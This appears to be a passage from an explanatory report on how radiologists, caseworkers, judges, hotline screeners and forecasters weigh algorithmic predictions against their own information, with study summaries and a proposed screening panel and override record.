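Here γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variation in the person's judgment is noise, relying on the AI is safe only if γ is below 0.2. If their errors coincide more, the AI must be better or the person's judgment worse for relying on the AI to be safe.

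Byun and Wilder compared answers from people and large language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Instructing the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Risk scores at a hotline may behave differently, but the model and the screener could still make the same errors. For example, if a family has just moved from another state, an empty file could lead both to underestimate the risk, and their agreement would then be little reassurance.

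### Radiologists with and without the clinical history

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well professionals combine a prediction with information the model lacks. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest x-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest x-rays and used only the image. The outside information was the clinical history, which consisted of the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. A history can change how an image should be interpreted. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

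Radiologists saw each x-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. They reported the probability of each condition and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most read x-rays from a different set of patients under each arrangement. A group of 33 read x-rays from the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and another 35 read x-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then with it. The main analysis covers two broad categories of finding and 41,920 observations.

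The researchers checked the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They had no certain diagnosis to use, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order tests selectively.

The AI alone came closer to this standard than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the curve of 0.85. This measures how well predictions separate patients with a condition from those without it, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The best calculated combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own readings reached 0.88, so the radiologists' readings could improve on the AI's predictions.

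Agarwal and colleagues found that access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average deviation from the standard by 4.0%. Access to the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly improve them on average. The AI improved readings when it gave a condition a very low probability. It made them worse when its predictions were uncertain, or when radiologists had been confident without it that nothing was wrong.

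The 4.0% improvement from the history is evidence that the radiologists had useful outside information, but it is hard to tell what it means for patients' health. The five specialists had also seen the history, so some of the improvement may reflect radiologists and specialists interpreting the same notes in the same way.

To find out how radiologists combined the evidence, the researchers compared readings of the same patients with and without the AI. They fitted an equation that is the odds rule in logarithms, with a weight on each part:

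log of new odds = 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + 0.88 × log of the radiologist's own odds

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give the AI's prediction and their own reading a weight of 1 each, and would use the AI's likelihood ratio among cases they had read the same way. The estimated weight on the AI was far too low. The equation also fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same x-ray.

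The two mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 10%, and the AI prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3 when considered alone. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would move to about 16%. If the two readings were independent, the correct probability would be 25%, and the radiologist would have moved too little. If the ratio is only 1.5 after accounting for the radiologist's own reading, the correct probability is 14%, and the radiologist has moved slightly too far. If it is 0.8, the correct probability is 8%, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

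Uncertain AI predictions did harm partly because radiologists adjusted their estimates in the wrong direction. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, but the researchers calculated that they should have lowered them.

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the x-ray. The researchers had told them so, shown them 50 examples of its output and required them to pass a comprehension test. The radiologists still double counted the information in the x-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these mistakes.

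### Employment caseworkers in Fribourg

*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested how caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg revised their expectations during their normal work. The analysis covers 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and the 86 caseworkers who advised them. An algorithm predicted how long each person would take to find a job. It used about 250 variables, including the caseworker's own assessments of the person's motivation, self-confidence and applications.

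After the first meeting, caseworkers recorded their own estimate of how long the person would be unemployed. The system then displayed the algorithm's prediction in a randomly chosen half of each caseworker's cases. About three months later, the caseworkers gave a new estimate. The system did not recommend any action, so there were no overrides to count, and the experiment measures how caseworkers respond to a prediction.

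Both estimates exist for only 1,174 cases. Caseworkers changed their expectations in both groups, since they had learned more about the job seekers in the meantime. Seeing the prediction led to only modest additional changes, mostly for people the algorithm expected to find work quickly. Caseworkers made the second estimate after they had seen how the job search was going, so it is hard to tell how they first reacted to the prediction.

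The algorithm's predictions were poor, so a weak response to them was not necessarily a mistake. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people remained unemployed, while the caseworkers' first estimates explained 3.3%. When the algorithm predicted 100 more days of unemployment for one person than for another, the actual difference averaged about four days. When the caseworkers' estimates differed by 100 days, the actual difference averaged about 33. Still, about 60% of the predictions differed from the caseworker's estimate in the direction of the actual outcome, so caseworkers could have gained some information from them.

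The algorithm had performed better on the data its developers used to build it. If an agency had taught the odds rule with those earlier figures, it would have told caseworkers to start from a number that deserved very little weight. Someone has to check the model's probabilities on current cases before workers use them in the odds rule.

The predictions had a clearer effect on what caseworkers did than on what they believed. The canton wanted caseworkers to give early support to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to schedule a second meeting within a month for people predicted to find work quickly, and these people then left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner attribute the caseworkers' response to fear of blame. A supervisor who sees that the algorithm expected someone to find work within two months may hold the caseworker responsible if it takes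 six.

Caseworkers who had not seen a prediction did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which counts against the explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases. The blame explanation fits the pattern of meetings, but it depends on the assumption that supervisors used the predictions to judge performance.

### Overriding to look skilled

Concern for reputation can also lead a worker to override an algorithm when the odds rule does not justify it. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows how this could happen even if nobody misunderstands the evidence. In its mathematical model, a worker sees an algorithm's forecast and then makes their own. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and less skilled workers are less accurate. Workers know their own skill level, but the manager does not. The manager sees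 both forecasts and later the outcome, and the worker wants to appear highly skilled.

The employer would do best if skilled workers used their own judgment and the others followed the algorithm. But any override would then prove that a worker was skilled, and less skilled workers would start overriding to get the same credit, so this arrangement cannot last. In the outcome that Weitzner describes, skilled workers always report their own forecast, and less skilled workers sometimes override an algorithm that is more accurate than they are.

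Suppose an algorithm is right 70% of the time, a skilled worker 80% and a less skilled worker 60%, and that each worker's mistakes are independent of the algorithm's. When they disagree with the algorithm, the skilled worker is right about 63% of the time and the less skilled worker only about 39%. Each override by the less skilled worker therefore makes an error more likely.

This behaviour becomes more common as the algorithm becomes less certain, because overriding it then reduces accuracy less. Skilled workers also disagree with a less certain algorithm more often, so disagreement looks more like a sign of skill.

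The theory assumes that workers care only about their reputation and that the manager always learns the outcome. A hotline learns the outcomes of only some reports, so a bad decision to close one can go unnoticed. On the other hand, real workers may fear punishment for overriding, which the theory leaves out. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, which suggests that relying on a computer can harm a professional's reputation. He does not test his theory on records of overrides.

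### Following a recommendation for cover

Workers may also follow a recommendation they think is wrong because it will protect them if the case ends badly. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looks for this in Kentucky judges' bail decisions. Before June 2011, pretrial officers could tell a judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, so the law added a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already get.

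An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), describes the setting in more detail. Its data cover about 131,000 bail decisions. About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate categories, but before the change judges had granted release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation over the phone by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases, which did not. Relative to the high-risk group, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the low- and moderate-risk groups, from a base of 31%. This figure may overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some had not done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, based on how decisions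 changed at the border between low and moderate risk. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the border with high risk.

Release without money bail also increased by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level in these cases.

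Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. Judges may also have accepted the legislature's view that they had been too strict. Either explanation would change how judges weighed the two possible errors, and the bail data do not show which mattered more.

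*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds a similar response to public pressure. Judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Missed court dates and rearrests changed little, so following the algorithm more closely seems to have protected the judges without noticeably improving their decisions.

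In the hotline example, the cover provided by the model's recommendation could stop a justified override. The agency treats a missed case of harm as four times as bad as a needless investigation, so its threshold for investigating is a 20% risk of harm. Suppose the screener expects only half the usual blame for a missed case if the model recommended closing the report. A miss is then twice as bad for the screener as a needless investigation, and the screener's own threshold rises to 33%. The screener may correctly estimate the risk at 25%, above the agency's threshold, and still close the report. Better training in probability would not help, because the estimate is already correct.

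Fear of blame can also lead workers to follow a recommendation to investigate. A screener with good evidence that a child is safe may fear that closing a high-scoring report will look reckless if anything goes wrong. Allegheny County's review of overrides had this effect on some workers.

### The override record

A worker who overrides a recommendation should write down the reason before anyone knows how the case ends. Five short entries are enough for a colleague to check the reasoning later. For the call about the six-year-old girl, they might read as follows:

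| Entry | A record someone can check | A record nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Screen out, estimated risk 10%, current model version | Low score |
| Decision | Screen in | Overrode the model |
| Fact relied on | Mother slurred her words and smelled of alcohol at Tuesday's school pick-up | Mother has a drinking problem |
| Source | Teacher who spoke to her, by phone | The school |
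| Why the inputs lack it | It happened this week, and the inputs contain only past records; she has no treatment record | The model lacks context |

The last entry requires the worker to check for double counting. In Kentucky, a judge who gave "flight risk" as a reason might have meant that the defendant had just bought a plane ticket, or that he had missed court before. The algorithm already included previous failures to appear, so the second meaning would add no new information.

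The entry for the fact should state what the source saw or heard, not what the worker concluded from it. Recording the source separately lets a reviewer see whether two overrides depend on the same caller, or whether the worker was passing on a rumour.

The form can discourage justified overrides if workers have to complete it only when they disagree with the model's recommendation, because following the recommendation then saves them time as well as protecting them from blame. An agency can reduce this problem by asking for the same five entries in a random sample of cases where the worker followed the recommendation. In those cases, the worker names the most important fact missing from the inputs and explains why it was not enough to change the decision.

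## Showing workers what the model cannot know

In the last entry of the override record, the worker is asked to explain why the model's inputs lack the fact they relied on. A worker who has never seen a list of those inputs can only guess. Agencies can show the list on the screen, but most of the evidence on whether this improves decisions comes from online experiments in which people predicted house prices or product demand. In the demand experiments, telling people which facts the algorithm used cut their errors by a quarter. In a house price experiment, similar prompts changed how people reasoned but did not make them significantly more accurate.

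### What a ranking of inputs leaves out

A common way to explain a prediction is to rank the inputs by how much each one changed it. SHAP, a widely used method, compares the model's prediction with what it would predict on average if a given input were unknown. The difference depends on which other inputs are known, so SHAP repeats the comparison for different combinations of them and averages the results.

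Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, showed such explanations to people who were guessing the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. On one of their sample screens, the participant's own guess is $160,000, the model's prediction is $112,900, and the explanation is as follows:

| Feature | Value | Effect on the prediction |
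|---|---|---|
| Year built | 1952 | −$11,500 |
| Living area above ground | 1,044 sq ft | −$8,400 |
| Fireplaces | 0 | −$10,300 |
| Garage capacity | 2 cars | −$500 |
| Feature X | 1460 | $0 |
| Feature Y | 100 | $0 |

Features X and Y were the year of remodelling and a rating of the house's material and finish, which the researchers had renamed and rescaled to make them hard to interpret. This model never received either one, so the zeros are correct. But SHAP also gives a zero when a model has an input that makes no difference to the prediction. Even a participant who knew what Feature Y meant could not tell from the table whether the model had received it. A very good finish would be a reason to go above $112,900 if the model lacked the rating, but not if the prediction already accounted for it.

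The finish does matter to the price. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used the same Ames data and found that adding the finish rating to a model raised its accuracy by 6.23 percentage points.

At a hotline, the ranking would usually have no row for the missing fact. In the invented call about the six-year-old girl, it might list her age and her lack of earlier referrals. It would look the same whether or not the teacher had mentioned that the mother was drunk.

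Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a more general limit in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. If a program computes an explanation from the inputs and the prediction, an ideal user who already has both could work out the explanation themselves. The explanation therefore gives them no new information about the case and does not change their best decision.

Real workers cannot take in hundreds of inputs, so a ranking may still draw their attention to a record they overlooked. That would help them use the information the model has, but it would not help them judge whether information the model lacks is important enough to justify an override.

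Explanations have a weak record even at improving decisions in general. Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found no significant improvement from adding an explanation. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on which words were highlighted.

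### A list of inputs and their dates

The simplest alternative is a list of what the model received about the family and how recent each record is. A screener who sees "child welfare records up to 30 September" can tell that the model has no information about a grandmother who moved in yesterday.

Practising screeners have asked for something like this. Kawakami and colleagues observed the Allegheny hotline, and their second study, *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"* (2022), used design concepts for the tool's screen to explore the difficulties workers had with it. In interviews from both studies, summarised by Holstein and colleagues, screeners were unsure what information the model had and wanted the interface to help them understand how the model complemented their other sources. The interviews are good evidence of what workers find confusing, but they don't show that a list would lead to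 better decisions.

The argument for including dates is inferred from individual cases. A list of inputs would have corrected the Douglas County caseworker who blamed a low score on a short criminal history. Dates would also have shown that the model's data could not include the parents' recent troubles.

The list should show the family's value for each input as well as the input's name. When the technical glitch in Allegheny corrupted some inputs, a screener who saw "earlier referrals: 0" next to a file full of referrals could have spotted the error immediately, whereas the name "earlier referrals" alone would not have revealed it.

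A full list of inputs is hard to read through when a model has hundreds of predictors. Holstein and colleagues limited their experiment to eight features so that participants could scan them all. A hotline could group the model's inputs by source database, show the few values that workers can easily check, and put the rest behind a link.

### Prompts that name the missing facts

A worker may read a list of inputs without thinking about what is missing from it. Holstein and colleagues tested a more direct approach, naming the missing facts and suggesting that people take them into account.

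The researchers recruited 664 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and social media. Each participant predicted the prices of 24 houses after seeing eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of those facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and the rating of material and finish. Its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 81% for a version that included them. The missing facts pointed to a higher price than the model's for half of the houses and a lower price for the other half, so participants could not succeed by always adjusting in the same direction.

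The first 12 houses were practice, and participants learned the actual price after each prediction. They received no feedback on the last 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

- One group received no prompt about what the model lacked.
- Another received a single prompt before the practice round, naming the three missing facts.
- The last group received the same prompt at the start and again with every house, with the missing facts highlighted in yellow.

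Repeated prompts changed how people combined the information. The researchers fitted an equation that predicted each participant's answer from the model's prediction and the three facts the model lacked. Its average squared error was almost halved in the group that saw the prompt with every house, so their answers followed that combination more closely.

This drop came entirely from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online. Without repeated prompts, they tended to rely less on the model and more on their own judgment of the house, including their judgment of facts the model already had. One experienced participant who saw the prompt only once wrote that the predictions did not help at all, "especially since they were missing information". Another, who saw repeated prompts, described starting from the model's prediction and adjusting it for the bathrooms and the finish, which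 is much closer to what the odds rule requires.

The prompts did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants in all three groups were more accurate than the model alone, by an average of about $17,800 per house. The advantage was about $17,500 with no prompt, $15,600 with a single prompt and $20,200 with repeated prompts. Repeated prompts reduced error by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 0.07 to an increase of about 0.01. They may therefore have a small benefit, but there is little reason to expect a large one.

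The single prompt seems to have made less experienced participants slightly less accurate. Their error rose by 0.035 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have reduced these participants' trust in the model without teaching them how to adjust for its gaps. If so, a hotline that tells new screeners once, during training, that the model "doesn't have the full picture" could encourage bad overrides.

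The setting may have made the prompts less useful than they would be at work. With eight facts and immediate feedback, even participants who received no prompt learned to use the bathrooms and the finish. Screeners have hundreds of facts to consider and often never learn what happened to the family. Holstein and colleagues think prompts might help more under those conditions, but they did not test this.

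Their experiment also gave participants exact values for the missing facts, which screeners seldom have. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier house price experiment that came closer to a screener's judgment, because participants could look at pictures of the houses as well as the tabulated facts. Holstein and colleagues cite it among studies in which people successfully used contextual information alongside an AI recommendation.

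In later work, Hemmer and colleagues attribute the different errors of people and AI systems to two asymmetries, one in the information each has and one in what each can do with it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that this framework does not explain how the person and the system should reconcile their information to reach one decision. Holstein's results illustrate the difficulty, since participants changed how they reconciled the two sources but were still not measurably more accurate.

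### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

People may fail to use outside information well because they treat every disagreement with an algorithm the same way. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naïve advice-weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A person makes a prediction, sees the algorithm's, and settles on a weighted average of the two, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not the person has information it lacks.

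Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 100 bottles of sunscreen and 100 umbrellas next week, and the manager expects 140 of each. The manager's sunscreen forecast is higher because of a festival next door, which isn't in the algorithm's data and will add 40 sales. The umbrella forecast is higher only because the manager read the same past sales differently, and the algorithm's forecast is correct. A manager who always splits the difference will order 120 of each, which is 20 bottles too few and 20 umbrellas too many.

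A manager who used only the outside information would add 40 to the sunscreen forecast and nothing to the umbrella forecast, and would get both right. Trusting the algorithm more in general would improve the manager's umbrella order but worsen the sunscreen order, and trusting it less would do the reverse.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this with online participants who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

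In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used. This helped them decide when to depart from its prediction and reduced their error by 25%, even though they could not see how the algorithm weighed those features. An agency could therefore help workers by disclosing the inputs of a vendor's model, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret.

A third experiment was designed to stop participants from averaging at all. It steered them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

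*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes that organisations ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, for simplified mathematical models, that asking for the adjustment produces more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The sunscreen example suggests why. A manager who forecasts from scratch has to work through the past sales again and may make a mistake. Estimating only the festival's effect leaves that work to the algorithm.

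The 25% improvement seems inconsistent with Holstein's house price experiment, where naming the missing facts had no significant effect. But the tasks were different, and Holstein's participants may have learned from feedback most of what the prompts were supposed to tell them. Neither experiment involved professionals making decisions about people. A screener also has to choose between two actions, so a better estimate of risk helps only if it changes which one they choose.

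### Practice on past cases

Training could teach workers which missing facts matter and how much, by letting them decide past cases and then showing them the outcomes. Holstein's experiment gives some idea of what such practice can do. After participants had practiced on 12 houses with feedback, 80% mentioned at least one of the missing facts when describing how they made their predictions. About 62% mentioned the bathrooms and 51% the finish, but only 4% mentioned the heating.

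They were right to ignore the heating, because adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The type of heating predicts a house's price well on its own, but the model's other inputs already captured most of that information. During practice, less experienced participants who had been prompted about the heating tried to use it. The prompt no longer had this effect by the test round, presumably because the feedback had shown them that using the heating didn't help.

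However, ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, so participants may have ignored it because it hardly varied. An agency preparing practice cases should ensure that each fact the model lacks is true in some cases and not in others. For a custody feud, the set should include feuding families where the child was safe and others where the child was being harmed. It should also include missing facts that raise the risk and others that lower it, or workers may learn only that the model's scores tend to be too high.

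Examples may not be enough without the right kind of feedback. Agarwal and colleagues showed examples to the radiologists in their study, but these did not prevent double counting.

Child welfare agencies will find it harder than Holstein did to give workers feedback, because the outcomes they can see depend on which reports they investigate. Practice cases drawn from investigated reports will teach workers little about the families whose reports the agency usually closes. The case files also have to include what the caller said, or workers will practise with only the information the model had.

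### Calculating what an explanation adds

Before putting an explanation on the screen, an agency can estimate whether it contains anything useful that workers are not already using. Guo and Hullman's two 2025 papers, written with different colleagues, both start with past decisions that workers made without the explanation, then compare the results of two imaginary decision-makers. One sees only the worker's decision, and the other also sees the explanation. Both know how often each combination of decision and explanation ended badly in the past, and always choose the action with the better expected result.

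value of the explanation = best result with the worker's decision and the explanation − best result with the worker's decision alone

Suppose a hotline is considering a warning that highlights families with three or more referrals in the past year. It has 1,000 past reports, and we assume it knows how each would have turned out without an investigation. As before, the penalty is 4 points for a missed case of harm and 1 point for a needless investigation.

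Workers closed 700 of the reports, including 70 harmful cases, and investigated the other 300, including 120 harmful cases. Someone who saw only these decisions could do no better than follow them. The cost would be 280 points for the 70 missed cases and 180 for the needless investigations, or 460 in total. Adding the warning divides the reports into four groups:

| Worker's decision | Warning | Reports | Harmful cases | Better action | Cost |
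|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Yes | 100 | 30 | Investigate | 70 |
| Close | No | 600 | 40 | Close | 160 |
| Investigate | Yes | 150 | 75 | Investigate | 75 |
| Investigate | No | 150 | 45 | Investigate | 105 |

The total is now 410 points, so the warning is worth up to 50 points per 1,000 reports. All of the gain comes from the 100 reports that workers closed despite several recent referrals. Investigating them would catch 30 more harmful cases but add 70 needless investigations.

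The warning has this value even though it comes from records the workers could already look up, because they had evidently not used those records fully. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's proof implies that the warning would add nothing for an ideal screener, who would already have made full use of the records.

An explanation can predict harm and still have no value by this measure. Suppose the hotline highlights children under five instead, and half of the 700 closed reports concern such children. If 12% of those reports are harmful cases, compared with 8% of the rest, the highlight predicts harm, but both rates are below the 20% threshold, so closing the reports is still the better action. If the risk among the investigated reports is above 20% in both age groups, the highlight changes no decisions and its value is zero.

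The calculation gives the value of the explanation's information if someone uses it perfectly. To find out how workers actually use it, Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend showing the explanation to a randomly chosen group and comparing their results with those of people who don't see it. If the warning saved 10 points per 1,000 reports in such a trial, workers would have gained only a fifth of the calculated 50. They might occasionally gain more than 50, because the warning could prompt them to reread the file and notice something else.

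People often fail to use much of the information available to them. Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 online participants tried to identify fake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%.

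Guo and colleagues also used the calculation to design a better ranking of inputs. They highlighted the features in the SHAP table through which the model offered information that people had not used in an earlier sample of decisions. They tested the highlights on 421 people from Prolific, who each priced 12 houses alone and then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Each participant worked with one of two models that were about equally accurate. One model used Features X and Y, so its predictions could add more to what people knew.

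With that model, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding the ordinary SHAP ranking gave almost the same reduction, 5.88 points, while adding both the ranking and the highlights gave 6.94. The highlights did not help with the model that lacked Features X and Y. The reduction with highlights was 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all the displays for that model.

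These highlights show people where the model has information they have missed, but a worker considering an override needs to see where the model lacks information. Guo and colleagues deliberately created the difference in information in their experiment, and they say the method still needs testing in real workplaces where people or models may have private information.

Private information also makes the calculation harder, because the analyst needs to know everything the worker knew, and a hotline's database doesn't contain what the screener heard on the phone. Guo, Ustun and Hullman treat the worker's decision as a rough summary of that information. The analyst first calculates the best result possible with the model's inputs alone, then the best result possible with those inputs and the workers' decisions. If the second result is better, the decisions contain useful information that the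 inputs lack, and the analyst uses the second result as the upper limit.

Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison between radiologists' written reports and the predictions of five models that read the same chest x-rays, using blood tests as the outcome. For every model, the reports and the predictions each contained information about the outcome that the other lacked. Guo and colleagues calculated this from the records of practising doctors, who did not use the predictions in their work.

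A decision reflects only the information that influenced it. Suppose a screener hears that the girl's mother was drunk, doesn't think to weigh it against the score, and closes the report. The decision is the same as if the teacher had never mentioned it, so the analyst will see no sign that the screener knew. A prompt about missing information is meant to bring out facts that workers know but fail to use, so the calculation will tend to underestimate the prompt's value. An agency can reduce this problem by having workers write down the main facts from the call in a sample of cases, whether or not they act on them, and adding those facts to the data.

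### A sample panel for a screening tool

The panel below is for the call about the six-year-old girl. It replaces the ranking of inputs and would appear with every case.

| Line | What the screener sees |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Of 100 children with this estimate, about 10 would come to serious harm without an investigation. We investigate at 20 or more. |
| The model used | Child's age: 6. Earlier referrals: 0. Earlier removals: 0. Mother's treatment records: none. Records up to 30 September. |
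| The model did not use | What this caller told you. Anything that has happened since 30 September. Parents' court records. |
| Your adjustment | Does anything the model did not use raise or lower the risk? Is it enough to cross 20 in 100? |
| Overlap | Could the records listed above already reflect part of it? |

The estimate is a frequency, which a screener can combine with a likelihood ratio. The panel leaves out the score because the Douglas County caseworkers talked about the scores they saw and never mentioned the removal rates. No experiment described here tested leaving out the score.

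The list of what the model used is meant to address the confusion that practising screeners described in interviews. The best evidence that it could improve accuracy is a 25% reduction in error among online participants in the product demand experiment. The dates and the family's own values are included because of the errors and misunderstandings in Allegheny and Douglas County.

Holstein's experiment supports repeating the list of missing facts with every case, since a single prompt may have made less experienced people perform worse. The experiment used online participants, and it gives stronger evidence that their reasoning changed than that their accuracy improved. The list names particular sources because a general warning that the model is incomplete would apply equally to every family.

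An agency has to choose carefully which missing facts to show workers. Holstein and colleagues warn that naming a fact may encourage workers to count it twice if the model's inputs already reflect it indirectly. An agency cannot check for this with data if nobody has ever recorded the fact. They saw no double counting in their experiment. Prompting workers to consider facts that depend on their impressions could also make existing biases worse. For example, a doctor may read a patient's emotional state less accurately when the patient comes from a different background.

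To answer the question about adjustment, the screener estimates only the effect of the outside information, as in the demand experiment that reduced error by 34%. If asked for a second overall judgment of the family, the screener might average it with the model's. For the girl, the screener would enter the mother's drinking and judge whether it more than doubles the odds of harm, roughly the increase needed to raise the probability from 10% to 20%.

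Screeners should need to write only a few words here. Holstein and colleagues cite psychological research in which experts who were asked to explain their criteria sometimes shifted towards reasons that were easy to express but less reliable. Screeners can complete the full override record later, if they decide to depart from the recommendation.

The question about overlap has the least direct support. The radiologists' double counting shows that professionals need help avoiding it, but no study described here tested whether asking the question reduces it. The question is useful in the girl's case because the panel shows that her mother has no treatment records, so the screener can see that such records have not already raised the estimate.

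Every line on the panel also takes time to read. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should report the effort and delay involved in combining human and AI judgments alongside any gain in accuracy, since a small gain may not justify a much slower decision. A hotline could start by showing the panel in a random half of its cases and recording how long each decision takes.

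## Measuring overrides when outcomes can be observed directly

Overrides are easiest to measure when the outcome becomes known whatever the worker decides. In demand forecasting, the algorithm's forecast is the recommendation, and any change a manager makes to it is an override. The company can compare both the original and revised forecasts with the same week's sales.

The table shows one week in an invented shop. The error is the gap between a forecast and the number of units sold.

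| Product | Algorithm's forecast | Manager's forecast | Units sold | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen | 100 | 140 | 130 | 30 | 10 |
| Bags of ice | 200 | 150 | 160 | 40 | 10 |
| Umbrellas | 100 | 110 | 95 | 5 | 15 |
| Batteries | 80 | 84 | 75 | 5 | 9 |
| Soap | 60 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Bread | 90 | 90 | 86 | 4 | 4 |

The manager changed the first four forecasts and reduced their average error from 20 units to 11, even though two of the changes made the forecasts less accurate.

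The fair test of an override compares the error before and after it on the same product. Suppose the algorithm was off by an average of 20 on the products the manager changed, and the changes cut that error to 11. The manager improved those forecasts, but would seem to be doing harm if head office compared the 11 with the average error of 3 on the products the manager left alone. Workers tend to override when something unusual is going on, and unusual cases are hard for anyone to predict. Comparing changed products with unchanged ones can also flatter a manager who only makes tiny changes to the forecasts for soap and bread.

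Even this test fails if the forecast affects the sales figure. If the shop had stocked only 150 bags of ice, it would have sold 150, and the manager's forecast would have looked perfect even though customers wanted 160. The company therefore needs to record when a product runs out.

### Adjusted forecasts in four companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, made this before-and-after comparison with more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Three manufactured medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. Software forecast each product's sales from its past sales, and staff adjusted the forecasts for events such as promotions.

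Staff at the three manufacturers adjusted most of the forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the research, gives adjustment rates of 61% to 92% at the manufacturers, compared with 8% and 14% for two groups of products at the retailer. Fildes and Goodwin note that the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast review meetings.

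At the manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by only 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters risk a large change only when they have reliable information about a coming event, and make small ones to show that they are doing their job or to hedge when a report is unreliable.

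Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, as when a forecaster raises a forecast of 600 to 650 and the company sells 580. The researchers looked for evidence that forecasters had correctly foreseen a promotion's effect but expected it too early, and found none. They blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that if the manufacturers had banned only upward adjustments, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

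Part of that difference may come from how percentage errors are calculated. Forecasting 50 units and selling 10 is an error of 400%, while forecasting 10 and selling 50 is an error of 80%, even though both forecasts miss by 40 units. A few overoptimistic forecasts for slow-selling products can therefore dominate the average. But Fildes and Goodwin also compared medians, which extreme values affect much less, and downward adjustments still did better.

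Later work supports the pattern. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that small adjustments often damaged accuracy and that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products.

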